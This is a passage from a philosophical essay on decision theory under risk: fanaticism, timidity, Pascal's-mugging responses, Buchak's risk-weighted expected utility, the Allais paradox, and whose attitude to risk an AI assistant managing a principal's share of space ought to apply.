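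They have three options. They can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which leads to fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness) if the devil can continue the series as long as he likes. They can refuse a swap somewhere along the way. This is timidity, which means turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize because its probability would fall very slightly. Or they can say that every ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Their preferences are then intransitive, and the devil can exploit them. After the last swap, he offers the original ticket back for a small fee, they gladly pay it, and he starts again.

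Bounded value leads to timidity, which seems harmless at first. With the exponential function and a saturation scale of 1,000 shares, the principal takes four swaps and refuses the fifth, keeping a 99.6% chance of 10,000 shares.

Beckstead and Thomas think timidity has worse implications in other cases. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can adjust it to save 10,000 lives 99% of the time it switches on, and 999 lives the rest of the time. If the machine switches on, the adjusted version will almost certainly save ten times as many lives, and at worst it will save one fewer. A further adjustment changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person must sometimes deny that the final machine is better than the original,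 and so must reject one of the adjustments.

A person near their ceiling can also be absurdly cautious. Offered a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery, they may refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if the misery would last one second longer. A ceiling doesn't rule out long shots either. If history seems to have been wonderful, someone whose values are bounded might put more weight on the remote possibility that historians faked the records, because helping people would make more difference to the total if the past was grim.

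Fanaticism has a worse problem than muggers. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can either build a utopia or fund research into whether it is possible after all. Fanatics would spend almost everything on the research for as long as any doubt remained. A fanatical assistant would use up the person's share looking for a way around the laws of physics, instead of supporting the happy lives the share was meant for.

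An assistant could also become fanatical by accident. Suppose it is 99% sure that its principal's value follows the exponential curve with a saturation scale of one share, and gives a 1% chance to linear value. If it averages the two, one share scores

0.99 × 0.632 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.64.

The stranger's offer scores about 1, nearly all from the linear part, so the assistant hands over the principal's share even though the principal almost certainly didn't want that. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to prove a general result of this kind, with moral theories in place of people. The assistant could avoid this by acting only on the most likely theory, but it would then completely ignore the chance that it was wrong, whether that chance was 1% or 49%.

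### The case for fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that fanaticism is the least bad option. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one life from malaria for certain or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He accepts that funding the research seems wrong, even fanatical, but doubts that such reactions are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

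One of his premises is that the ranking of two gambles shouldn't change when all the amounts of value in both are multiplied by the same number. Suppose a principal won't give up one share for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If they would give up a billionth of a share for such a chance, they violate the premise, because they would refuse the same trade with every amount multiplied by a billion. If they wouldn't give up any amount, however small, then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that a speck of dust at the higher probability is at least as good as a galaxy at the lower one.

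A principal with bounded value will choose the first answer, and I see little reason for them to be ashamed of it.

Their attitude depends on scale because they think later shares add less than earlier ones. Wilkinson replies that every unit of moral value is by definition worth the same. That is true, but it doesn't determine how to rank gambles over those units.

His most original argument concerns ignorance about distant places. It relies on stochastic dominance, which compares gambles by their chances of reaching each level of value. Suppose the principal cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and is very unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which nothing they do can affect. The argument then runs as follows:

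1. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, one extra share barely changes the chance that the total passes any given level.
2. A tiny chance of a huge enough prize changes it more, at every level. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is better than the sure share.
3. Now suppose that years of research would reveal exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Once the amount is known, it adds the same number to every outcome and shouldn't affect the choice.
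4. Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore choose the sure share after the research, whatever it revealed. Yet they must choose the long shot before it.

Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational. A fanatic avoids it by choosing the long shot both times. An opponent can say that a known background makes a difference, as it does on many bounded views, but then the right choice depends on what happened in the Indus Valley.

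The argument relies on the rule that if we know what we would prefer after learning more, we should prefer it already. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics break this rule too. They can construct a St Petersburg game that they value above any of its possible payoffs. Like Lin, they know that whatever their ticket turns out to be worth, they will wish they had swapped it for an unplayed one.

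Russell finds a similar fault in an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that rests on separability. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Two other games, X and Y, also depend on a separate coin toss. X creates one life if the coin lands heads, and one life fewer than twice W's number if it lands tails. Y does the reverse. X and Y each have a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7 and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice W's number, as do the two copies of W, so the same result would have to be better than itself.

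Defenders can limit these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the principles then support fanaticism again. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, but he thinks every consistent view in this area is very strange.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), the most recent book on the subject, Christian Tarsney argues that reason requires neither fanaticism nor its rejection, and permits a range of attitudes between the extremes. If he is right, the assistant cannot decide what to do with the stranger's offer from arguments about rationality alone, and needs to know its principal's attitude to risk.

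### Ignoring tiny chances

The simplest way to refuse the stranger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived it. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that we live only once and make too few choices to expect extremely unlikely gambles to succeed. If the assistant treats probabilities below one in 100,000 as zero, it refuses the stranger whatever he promises.

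Monton's reason is weaker for a principal who might live for millions of years, and ignoring small risks would be dangerous for them. Suppose the assistant ignores one-in-a-million risks, and so takes such a risk of losing the share every day for a trivial convenience. After 3,000 years, the chance that the share is gone is about two in three.

The rule is also unclear unless it specifies what counts as one outcome. The running gamble has a 10% chance of winning twenty shares, but each exact way of winning, down to which stars and in what order, has a chance far below the threshold. If the assistant ignores each of these outcomes, it ignores the whole 10% chance of winning. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* makes this objection to simple versions of the rule. It also describes an alternative called tail discounting, which ignores the very best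 and very worst outcomes instead, so that it doesn't matter how finely we divide the outcomes.

Tail discounting still doesn't protect the principal from the devil's offers. With the same threshold, they take 11,507 swaps and stop only when another would push the chance that the ticket works below one in 100,000. They almost certainly end with nothing, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

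A dealer can also exploit the rule. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the assistant will get to choose between one extra share and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million shares. Before the assistant knows whether it will get the choice, the long shot has only a one-in-a-million chance overall, so the assistant ignores it and would pay the dealer a little to remove that option. If the choice does arrive, the long shot is above the threshold and looks far better than the extra share, so the assistant would pay the dealer to restore it.

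Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for treating tiny probabilities as zero. Our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and in such cases we may have good reason to round down. This fits the case of the stranger well, because the assistant knows nothing that could distinguish odds of one in 10¹⁶ from one in 10³⁰. The argument wouldn't apply to a fair lottery known to have 10¹⁶ tickets, so a principal who also wants to refuse that gamble needs another reason.

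### Doubting claims of great influence

Robin Hanson suggested that the more people the mugger's story involves, the less likely it is to be true. If one person decides the fate of N others, somebody picked at random from that group has only about a one-in-N chance of being that person. The assistant should therefore start by dividing the probability of any such story by the number of people it involves.

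The stranger's 10¹⁸ shares could support 10⁴⁰ people. After the penalty, his offer would support at most about one person on average, while the principal's own share can support 10²². So the assistant refuses, and it would also refuse a larger promise, because the penalty grows in proportion to the promise.

Applied consistently, the penalty also makes it hard to believe that the principal owns a share at all, since owning one gives a single person control over whether 10²² others exist. Good records could overcome this, because it takes about 73 independent observations that each double the odds. If the stranger's promise is large enough, however, nobody could ever collect enough evidence, and the assistant would have to keep disbelieving him even if it saw him rearranging galaxies.

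The penalty only partly applies to Bostrom's mugger because, although the mugger mentions many orphans who would benefit, the happy days that outweigh the wallet in Pascal's calculation are all Pascal's own. The penalty also works only if the assistant is completely sure of it. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, a large enough promise makes the offer attractive again.

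### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney uses the mathematics behind the Indus Valley argument for a more moderate purpose. Stochastic dominance by itself requires very little, so someone may keep the share rather than take the gamble in the running example. But when people are uncertain enough about how much value exists elsewhere, stochastic dominance starts to rule out keeping it.

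In the running gamble, suppose the principal cares about the total number of happy lives everywhere and thinks there is a 50% chance that the amount elsewhere is within twenty shares of their best estimate. Suppose also that extreme amounts remain fairly likely, as in a Cauchy distribution. Then, for any given total, taking the gamble gives a better chance of exceeding it than keeping the share does. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the total should take the gamble, even if they think value has a ceiling.

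Longer odds require wider uncertainty. With a Cauchy distribution, a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize is better than one sure share if the typical uncertainty is about a billion shares, or a quarter of the reachable stars. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's view that reasonable people are uncertain enough for gambles at odds of this kind to be better, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are. At the stranger's odds of one in 10¹⁶, the uncertainty would have to be about 10¹⁶ shares, or 2.5 million times all the reachable stars.

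The universe may well be big enough for that, so this approach doesn't guarantee a refusal. Whether the assistant should refuse the stranger depends on cosmology and on how fast the probabilities shrink for extreme amounts of value. If they shrink as quickly as in a bell curve, dominance no longer favours the long shot. Nor does dominance rule out refusing on behalf of a principal who cares only about their own life or their own part of space, because lives in other galaxies add no uncertainty to what is at stake for them. In that case, the assistant can keep the share.

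## Aversion to risk itself, apart from diminishing returns

A principal with linear value may still refuse the running gamble, because they dislike risk itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses coffee to show how aversion to risk itself differs from diminishing returns. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but will risk a guaranteed cup only for a very large prize. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two, but only the second person would be pleased to be given a second cup.

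### Risk-weighted expected utility

The best-known theory that allows for the second person's attitude comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It adds a risk function, r, to the usual utilities and probabilities. List the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, with utility u₁, to the best, with utility uₙ, and let pᵢ be the chance of getting outcome i or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

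REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

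Buchak's standard example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², so a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.81 and a 10% chance gets only 0.01. This is the same as valuing a gamble at the average of the *worse* of two independent plays. With linear value, and ignoring the odd star system, the running gamble is worth

0 + 0.1² × 20 = 0.2 shares.

The principal refuses a 10% chance of twenty shares. They would want either a prize of about a hundred shares at the same odds or at least a 22% chance of winning twenty.

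Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider r(p) = p² pretty extreme, since someone with this risk function who values money linearly would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $299. But the principal would refuse the running gamble even with much milder risk aversion. If r(p) = pᵏ, any k above about 1.3 is enough, and someone with k = 1.3 who values money linearly would risk $100 on a coin toss to win about $146.

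Aversion to risk itself doesn't prevent fanaticism. If value is linear in resources and the risk function is r(p) = p², a principal would still give up their share for a one-in-a-million chance of more than a trillion shares.

### Choices that reveal the difference

A principal with r(p) = p² and linear value has the same certainty equivalent for the running gamble, 0.2 shares, as a principal whose value grows with the square root of resources and who gives risk no extra weight. The two agree about every gamble between a single prize and nothing, so an assistant could not tell which was which from their answers to such offers, however many it saw.

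The two principals choose differently when the stake is small. Suppose the assistant could stake a thousandth of the share at the same odds as the running gamble. The square-root principal would accept, because their utility curve is nearly straight over such a small change. The risk-weighting principal would refuse, because they give a 10% chance a weight of 0.01 whatever the stake.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described another test, which consists of two choices between lotteries. Philosophers now usually set the prizes at one and five million dollars. The version below uses shares instead, and "nothing" means one star system.

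| Choice | Option | Two shares | One share | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | – | 100% | – |
| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | 10% | – | 90% |
| Second | D | – | 11% | 89% |

Many people choose A over B because A is safe, and then C over D because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and C has the bigger prize. No utility function allows both choices. If getting nothing scores 0, B beats A exactly when 0.1 times the score of two shares is more than 0.11 times the score of one share, and C beats D under the same condition.

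Risk-weighted expected utility does allow someone to prefer both A to B and C to D. With linear value and r(p) = p², A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121.

| Principal | Running gamble | Same odds, a thousandth of the share staked | Allais choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, r(p) = p | Accepts | Accepts | B and C |
| Square-root value, r(p) = p | Refuses | Accepts | B and C |
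| Logarithmic value, r(p) = p | Refuses | Accepts | A and D |
| Linear value, r(p) = p² | Refuses | Refuses | A and C |

The Allais choices don't prove that somebody has a risk function like Buchak's. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) discusses a study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of his 38 subjects made the Allais choices. Of the seven who explained both answers, only two gave reasons that clearly fit her theory, two seemed to be reacting to what felt like a loss, and three gave a mixture of reasons. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that an assistant should ask for reasons as well as choices.

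### Why a person might be entitled to this attitude

Utilities measure how good each outcome is, and probabilities measure how likely it is. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that these don't settle how much a person should care about the best tenth of cases compared with the rest. A plain average is one answer, but she sees no special reason to prefer it. She describes the risk function as a balance between two virtues: prudence, which keeps the worst possibilities from being too bad, and venturesomeness, which makes the best ones as good as possible.

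Buchak's theory doesn't permit every preference. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that it requires every possible improvement to count in a gamble's favour, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. A person who follows the theory therefore never violates stochastic dominance.

Expected utility theory also does not explain ordinary caution about small sums well. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110, they must also refuse a coin toss that risks $1,000, however large the prize. With linear value and r(p) = p², a person refuses the small bet but accepts the large one if the prize is above $3,000.

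### The objection from independence

A lottery with a hundred tickets shows what is supposed to be wrong with the Allais choices. One ticket pays one share under A and nothing under B. Ten tickets pay one share under A and two under B. The remaining 89 pay one share under both. Changing only those 89 tickets, so that they pay nothing under both, turns A into D and B into C.

By Savage's sure-thing principle, tickets that pay the same either way shouldn't affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A should prefer D. The independence axiom requires the same for lotteries with known probabilities. This requirement is hard to deny when we look at the tickets one at a time, since only one will be drawn.

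*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three responses to the Allais choices: giving up expected utility theory, calling the choices irrational, or redescribing the outcomes. Buchak gives up the theory. For her, the 89 tickets matter because they are part of a guarantee under A, while D offers no guarantee.

Those who redescribe the outcomes say that losing under B is worse than losing under C, because the loser under B will regret giving up a sure share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that expected utility theory rules nothing out if we may always redescribe outcomes this way. The two explanations can also require an assistant to act differently, since a principal who only fears regret might not mind a gamble they never hear about, whereas Buchak's principal would still object to it.

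### Leaving money on the table

A person who weights risk can turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher James Joyce describes Jacob, who values money linearly and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Jacob values the ticket at 0.3² dollars, or 9 cents, so he refuses. Another bookmaker offers to buy an identical ticket from him for 50 cents, which would oblige Jacob to pay $1 if the event occurs. He values that obligation at −1 + 0.7² = −0.51 dollars, so he wants at least 51 cents and refuses again. Accepting both offers would have made him 40 cents richer for certain, because the tickets would have cancelled out.

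Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should compare whole plans rather than consider the bets one at a time, and the best plan is to accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, it isn't irrational for him to miss a gain he couldn't have foreseen. This seems right, but it means the assistant has to forecast future offers before it can evaluate the current one, even when the principal's value is linear.

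The principal may also make a plan and later want to abandon it. Suppose the Allais lottery for A and B takes place in two stages. The organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is one of the 89 that give one share under either option. If it isn't, the principal chooses between one share for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of two. Before the announcement, the principal wants to take the certain share, since they prefer A to B. But once they face the choice, they value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 shares and want to take it. If they foresee this, they would give up as much as 0.0099 shares, or almost ten billion star systems, to prevent themselves from choosing later.

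One remedy is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. Some philosophers doubt that it is rational to carry out a plan one no longer likes. An assistant could carry out the plan without requiring the principal to give up ten billion star systems, but it would have to ignore the principal's change of mind.

### Bets in bulk

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Both choices make sense for someone who values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that a single bet is worth −$25 to such a person and a hundred together are worth about $4,005.

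The running gamble changes in the same way. If the assistant can divide the share into a hundred parcels and stake each one independently, the whole is worth about 1.66 shares instead of 0.2. Eleven parcels are enough for the principal to accept the gamble.

Thoma turns this into an objection. Everyone faces a long series of risky choices, and a person who plans resolutely should treat them as one large gamble. Over enough independent bets, risk-weighted expected utility implies nearly the same choices as ordinary expected utility, so it can't justify the everyday caution that made it attractive. If people may instead consider each bet alone, what the theory implies depends on how they happen to group their choices.

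This objection is strong for small bets, and a principal who lives for millions of years will face many of them. It has less force against refusing the running gamble, because a single loss takes almost everything and later bets can't make up for it. But it stays strong if the principal cares equally about the lives in everybody's shares. If ten billion owners take independent gambles of this kind, the total number of happy lives will almost certainly come close to doubling, and one more gamble adds nearly its full average value.

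The theory's results also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg point out that even a sure million dollars is a gamble, because life can still go well or badly afterwards. They replaced each Allais prize with a bell curve of possible lives. With a fairly narrow curve and r(p) = p², B scored 0.900 and A scored 0.887, so the theory no longer produced the choices it was meant to explain. Buchak answers that a fortune mainly makes the worst lives less likely, and that curves skewed in this way can restore the Allais choices. She adds that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value.

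A share of space is uncertain in the same way, since it may turn out better or worse than expected. But in the running gamble, as much uncertainty as Thoma and Weisberg used would lower the value of the guaranteed share only to about 0.89, still far above 0.2.

### Dislike of risk within expected utility theory

A person may be able to dislike risk itself without violating the independence axiom. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that expected utility theory can separate this dislike from diminishing returns, contrary to the usual view.

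They imagine a "yardstick", a second good with two special properties. Each unit of it is worth the same to the person, whatever else they have, so trades that involve no risk reveal how much each share is worth in yardstick units. And having more of the yardstick never changes which gambles over shares the person prefers. They prove that the person's utility function must then have the form

u(w) = g(f(w)),

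where f(w) is the value of having w for certain and g is the attitude to pure risk. g is either a straight line or

g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α,

with α above zero for someone who dislikes risk and below zero for someone who likes it.

If f is a straight line and α is positive, u is the exponential bounded function, apart from its scale. A principal whose choices fit that function with a saturation scale of one share may therefore think that the second share adds little, or may value every share equally and dislike risk. Both kinds of principal would make the same choices between gambles over shares. The Allais choices don't distinguish them either, because both obey the independence axiom.

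The assistant would have to ask about trades that involve no risk. As a proxy for the yardstick, Alaoui and Penta suggest the number of anonymous strangers who each receive a fixed gift. The assistant could ask how many gifts the principal would give up to go from one share to two, and how many to go from 19 to 20. If the numbers are equal, f is linear and the caution comes from α. But this test doesn't work for people who care less about the millionth stranger's gift than about the first, as some do.

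### When caution favours extinction

Risk aversion can count against the status quo, even though cautious people often prefer to keep what they have. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example with four possible futures for humanity, whose value he measures in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
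| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, raise it by the same amount through a charity that works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction has the best average outcome, adding about a billion happy years.

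With r(p) = p^1.5, the order reverses. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk function shrinks its weight to about one in 32 million. The miserable future, as the worst outcome, gets a weight of about one in 7 million, nearly five times as much. Anything that helps humanity survive makes both futures more likely, so hastening extinction ranks first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last. Pettigrew also argues that even donors who are not averse to risk should accept this ranking, because they are choosing for people who are.

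He doesn't urge anyone to act on the argument, and says he doesn't know what to conclude from it. The result also depends on the guesses in the table. If the chance of the miserable future is below about one in 24 million, the same calculation once again favors preventing extinction. It can also do so if the donation makes the futures in which humanity survives better as well as more likely.

Some critics treat this argument as a reason to reject Buchak's theory. The theory's main attraction is that it fits ordinary caution, but cautious people would be appalled at the idea of ending humanity to avoid a one-in-10-million risk. Pettigrew replies that expected utility theory also has shocking implications about the far future, such as that we should let a million people die for a minute increase in the chance that humanity lasts a billion years. That is true, but expected utility theory is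 supported by arguments that don't depend on how well it fits intuitions, so shocking implications do more damage to Buchak's theory.

The same reasoning could lead a cautious principal to leave their share empty. Suppose that if the assistant settles the share, it will fill with either happy people or equally miserable ones. A principal with linear value who maximizes expected value wants it settled unless the chance of misery is above 50%, but the same principal with r(p) = p² wants it left empty once that chance is above 29%.

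## Whose attitude to risk counts when acting for another

An assistant may know that its principal values every share equally and still not know whether to take the running gamble. If reasonable people can weigh good and bad outcomes differently, as Buchak thinks, then the principal, the company that built the assistant, and each of the people who would live in the share may have different attitudes to risk, and the assistant can act on only one of them.

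### Three answers

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma starts with a patient who has a life-threatening illness. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. Each year is worth the same to the patient. A risk-neutral patient picks the second treatment, but it also seems reasonable to pick the first, giving up an extra 0.2 years on average to avoid the chance of losing 18.

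Now suppose someone else has to choose and knows everything about the patient's values. Thoma distinguishes three views. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the required view, the chooser must apply one attitude for everybody, such as risk neutrality or great caution. On the deferential view, the chooser should use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it.

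Buchak takes it as obvious that we should defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it. Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because the chooser will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma points out that if the attitude is up to the chooser, it is hard to see why the chooser may be more cautious than the other person but never bolder. Bovens's reason also applies poorly to AI, because a company that made its assistants choose more cautiously to avoid blame would be serving its own interests.

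Thoma thinks the case for deference is stronger when the choice would ordinarily belong to the person affected than when, for example, a government sets a safety rule. The choice in the running gamble would ordinarily belong to the principal, who owns the share and could answer the offer themselves. So if the gamble affects nobody else and the assistant knows the principal's attitude to risk, the assistant should normally follow that attitude.

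### Caution as a goal or as a method

Suppose a principal with linear value would refuse the running gamble, but the assistant accepts it and wins. The principal now has twenty times as much of what they value. Did the assistant fail them?

Thoma's answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Some philosophers, including Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, hold that people care about chances for their own sake. On this view, the principal wanted security and lost it as soon as the assistant placed the bet. Any reason to respect the principal's other wishes is also a reason to respect the wish for security.

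For Buchak, the risk function only describes how someone pursues what they want. On this view, the lucky principal got everything they wanted, but in a way they wouldn't have chosen. Thoma compares this to a shopper who always picks the left of two identical lettuces. A friend who picks the one on the right doesn't wrong the shopper. Thoma allows that attitudes to risk may matter more than the shopper's habit, because they can be part of a person's character, but adds that a cautious person might be happy to have a more daring agent.

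The lettuce example is a poor match for the running gamble, because the shopper gets the same dinner either way, while nine in ten principals would lose nearly everything. But the point about daring agents is a good one, and it means that knowing whether the principal would take the gamble matters less than knowing whether they want an assistant that takes such gambles for them.

### Buchak's cautious default

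The assistant often won't know the person's attitude to risk. For such cases, Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes choosing as if the person had the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, then switching to their real attitude once it is known.

Her reason is that a chooser should be able to answer complaints. If no reasonable person would have rejected the gamble as too risky, then someone who loses has no ground for complaint. She gives the example of a driver who finds that the back seat belts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off with the belts broken, but not to repair them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without belts. Tastes are different from attitudes to risk. If you are buying ice cream for a friend and don't know which flavour they like, no flavour is the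 default, and the slightest evidence is enough to choose one.

Buchak considers it unreasonable to look only at the worst outcome, so the rule doesn't require that. She suggests, very speculatively, that the limit is to give the worse half of the outcomes roughly five times as much weight as the better half. The risk function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to this. With linear value, it makes the running gamble worth about 0.06 shares, so the assistant refuses it.

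The table gives the smallest prize that would justify staking one share, if losing leaves one star system.

| Chance of winning | Prize needed, risk-neutral | Prize needed, r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 shares | 316 shares |
| 25% | 4 shares | 32 shares |
| 50% | 2 shares | 5.7 shares |
| 90% | 1.1 shares | 1.3 shares |

The default has a drawback for offers that fall between the two columns. An assistant that turns down a coin toss for five shares gives up one and a half shares on average, and a principal who turns out to be risk-neutral might well complain about that.

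Buchak considers this objection and admits she doesn't know why people may complain about a loss but not about a missed gain. She thinks the rule simply fits how we behave. But the seat belt example makes the rule look more secure than it is, because being a little late hardly matters to the passengers. If the repair made them miss a wedding, the driver probably ought to ask first.

A default that would give up less expected value is the typical attitude of people like the principal. Buchak isn't sure that this is justified, but replies that her rule already lets us use statistics about similar people if we can learn enough about this person from them. Otherwise, she says, they are a poor basis for gambling with someone's life.

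The rule also gives the assistant a default only for the principal's risk function. The assistant may not know the utility function either, and a principal's caution can come from diminishing returns in that function. Buchak offers no default there and treats utility like the choice of ice cream. An assistant that knows neither function would have to be very careful about the risk function but could guess freely about the utility function, even though a wrong guess about either could lose the share.

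### Possible futures as separate people

Buchak has since returned to the missing explanation. In the abstract of a talk, Buchak (2026) argues for a tight connection between making a risky choice for one person and distributing benefits and burdens across several. In a public lecture in Canberra later that month, she accepted that the ordinary preference for caution on behalf of others needs a justification, according to ANU's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026). She also discussed a puzzle about why imposing a risk on someone differs from denying them a chance of a benefit.

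The running gamble shows how the connection could work if we treat the principal's ten equally likely futures as ten people. If the assistant refuses the gamble, each person gets one share. If it accepts, one person gets twenty shares and the other nine get a single star system each. Accepting doubles the total, but many people would think it unfair to the nine.

Thoma objects that if caution is a matter of fairness between the principal's possible futures, it should still be required when the assistant knows that the principal is bold, which Buchak denies. A defender could answer that the principal can consent for all ten futures, whereas ten separate people can't consent for each other. Another problem is circularity, because Buchak originally used her cautious default to argue that society should give priority to people who are worse off. She can't also rest the default on that priority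 without independent support for one of them.

### When two owners disagree

A couple might own a share together and disagree about whether to take the gamble. In M-Phi's *What we together risk*, Richard Pettigrew describes being caught in mist while climbing a mountain on Skye with a friend. They agreed about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but Pettigrew wanted to turn back and his friend wanted to go on. Pettigrew thinks that if his friend had been forced to decide for both of them, the friend should have turned back.

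Pettigrew reacts differently to a choice between staying in Bristol, which he and his partner knew they would like, and moving to Paris, which might have been much better or somewhat worse. He was again the more cautious of the two, but he thinks his partner would have been justified in choosing either city for both of them. By moving to Paris they risked only disappointment, rather than the injury they risked on the mountain.

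Pettigrew defines harm as falling below some fixed level of well-being, not merely ending up worse off than before. By that definition, the running gamble is like the Paris case, because a couple who lose still own a star system. The assistant could then side with either partner. But a partner may feel that losing a trillion star systems is a harm and not just a disappointment.

The most cautious person in a large group can't have a veto either. Suppose 4.5 million people out of five million want to replace coal plants with nuclear ones, but the others would not accept the risk of an accident. Pettigrew thinks it is acceptable for the government to build the nuclear plants. He says he is still looking for a theory that explains all three reactions.

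### One user or a million

A developer who sets one assistant's attitude to risk sets it for every copy. As a result, it is often unclear whether an artificial agent acts for its individual user or for those who control many such agents, such as designers and regulators. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer might have to decide a hundred such cases at once, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue then seems unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving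 fewer than 100.

She gives a similar example with self-driving cars. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only 0.7%.

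Users can't resolve the conflict by agreeing on a common setting. When everyone adopts the bolder policy, the total becomes more predictable, but the odds in each person's own case stay the same. Thoma doesn't say whether designers should follow users' attitudes to risk or aim for the better total. Following users almost certainly makes the total worse, but aiming for the better total imposes choices that many users would reject, on a matter about which reasonable people disagree.

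Suppose a million owners use copies of one assistant, and each owner is offered the running gamble. The results are independent, and any winnings come from unclaimed stars. If every copy accepts, the owners' total holdings will almost certainly come close to doubling, but about 900,000 owners will be left with one star system each.

Whether the developer should care about the total depends on what the owners want the shares for. The rescue centre serves strangers whose lives count equally, so it makes sense to save as many as possible. Owners who want happy lives to exist, and don't mind whose share those lives are in, can reason in the same way and tell their assistants to accept. But if the owners want the resources for themselves, a larger total doesn't help the 900,000 unless the winners have agreed to compensate them, and the developer has no right to make that trade on their behalf.

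Thoma's calculations also require independent results, but the results of many gambles with space would be correlated. If every copy stakes its principal's share on the same theory of physics, they all win or all lose. Together, the million owners then face a 10% chance of twenty million shares and a 90% chance of a million star systems. This is the running gamble on a larger scale, so the number of copies gives the developer no reason to be bolder than a single owner would be.

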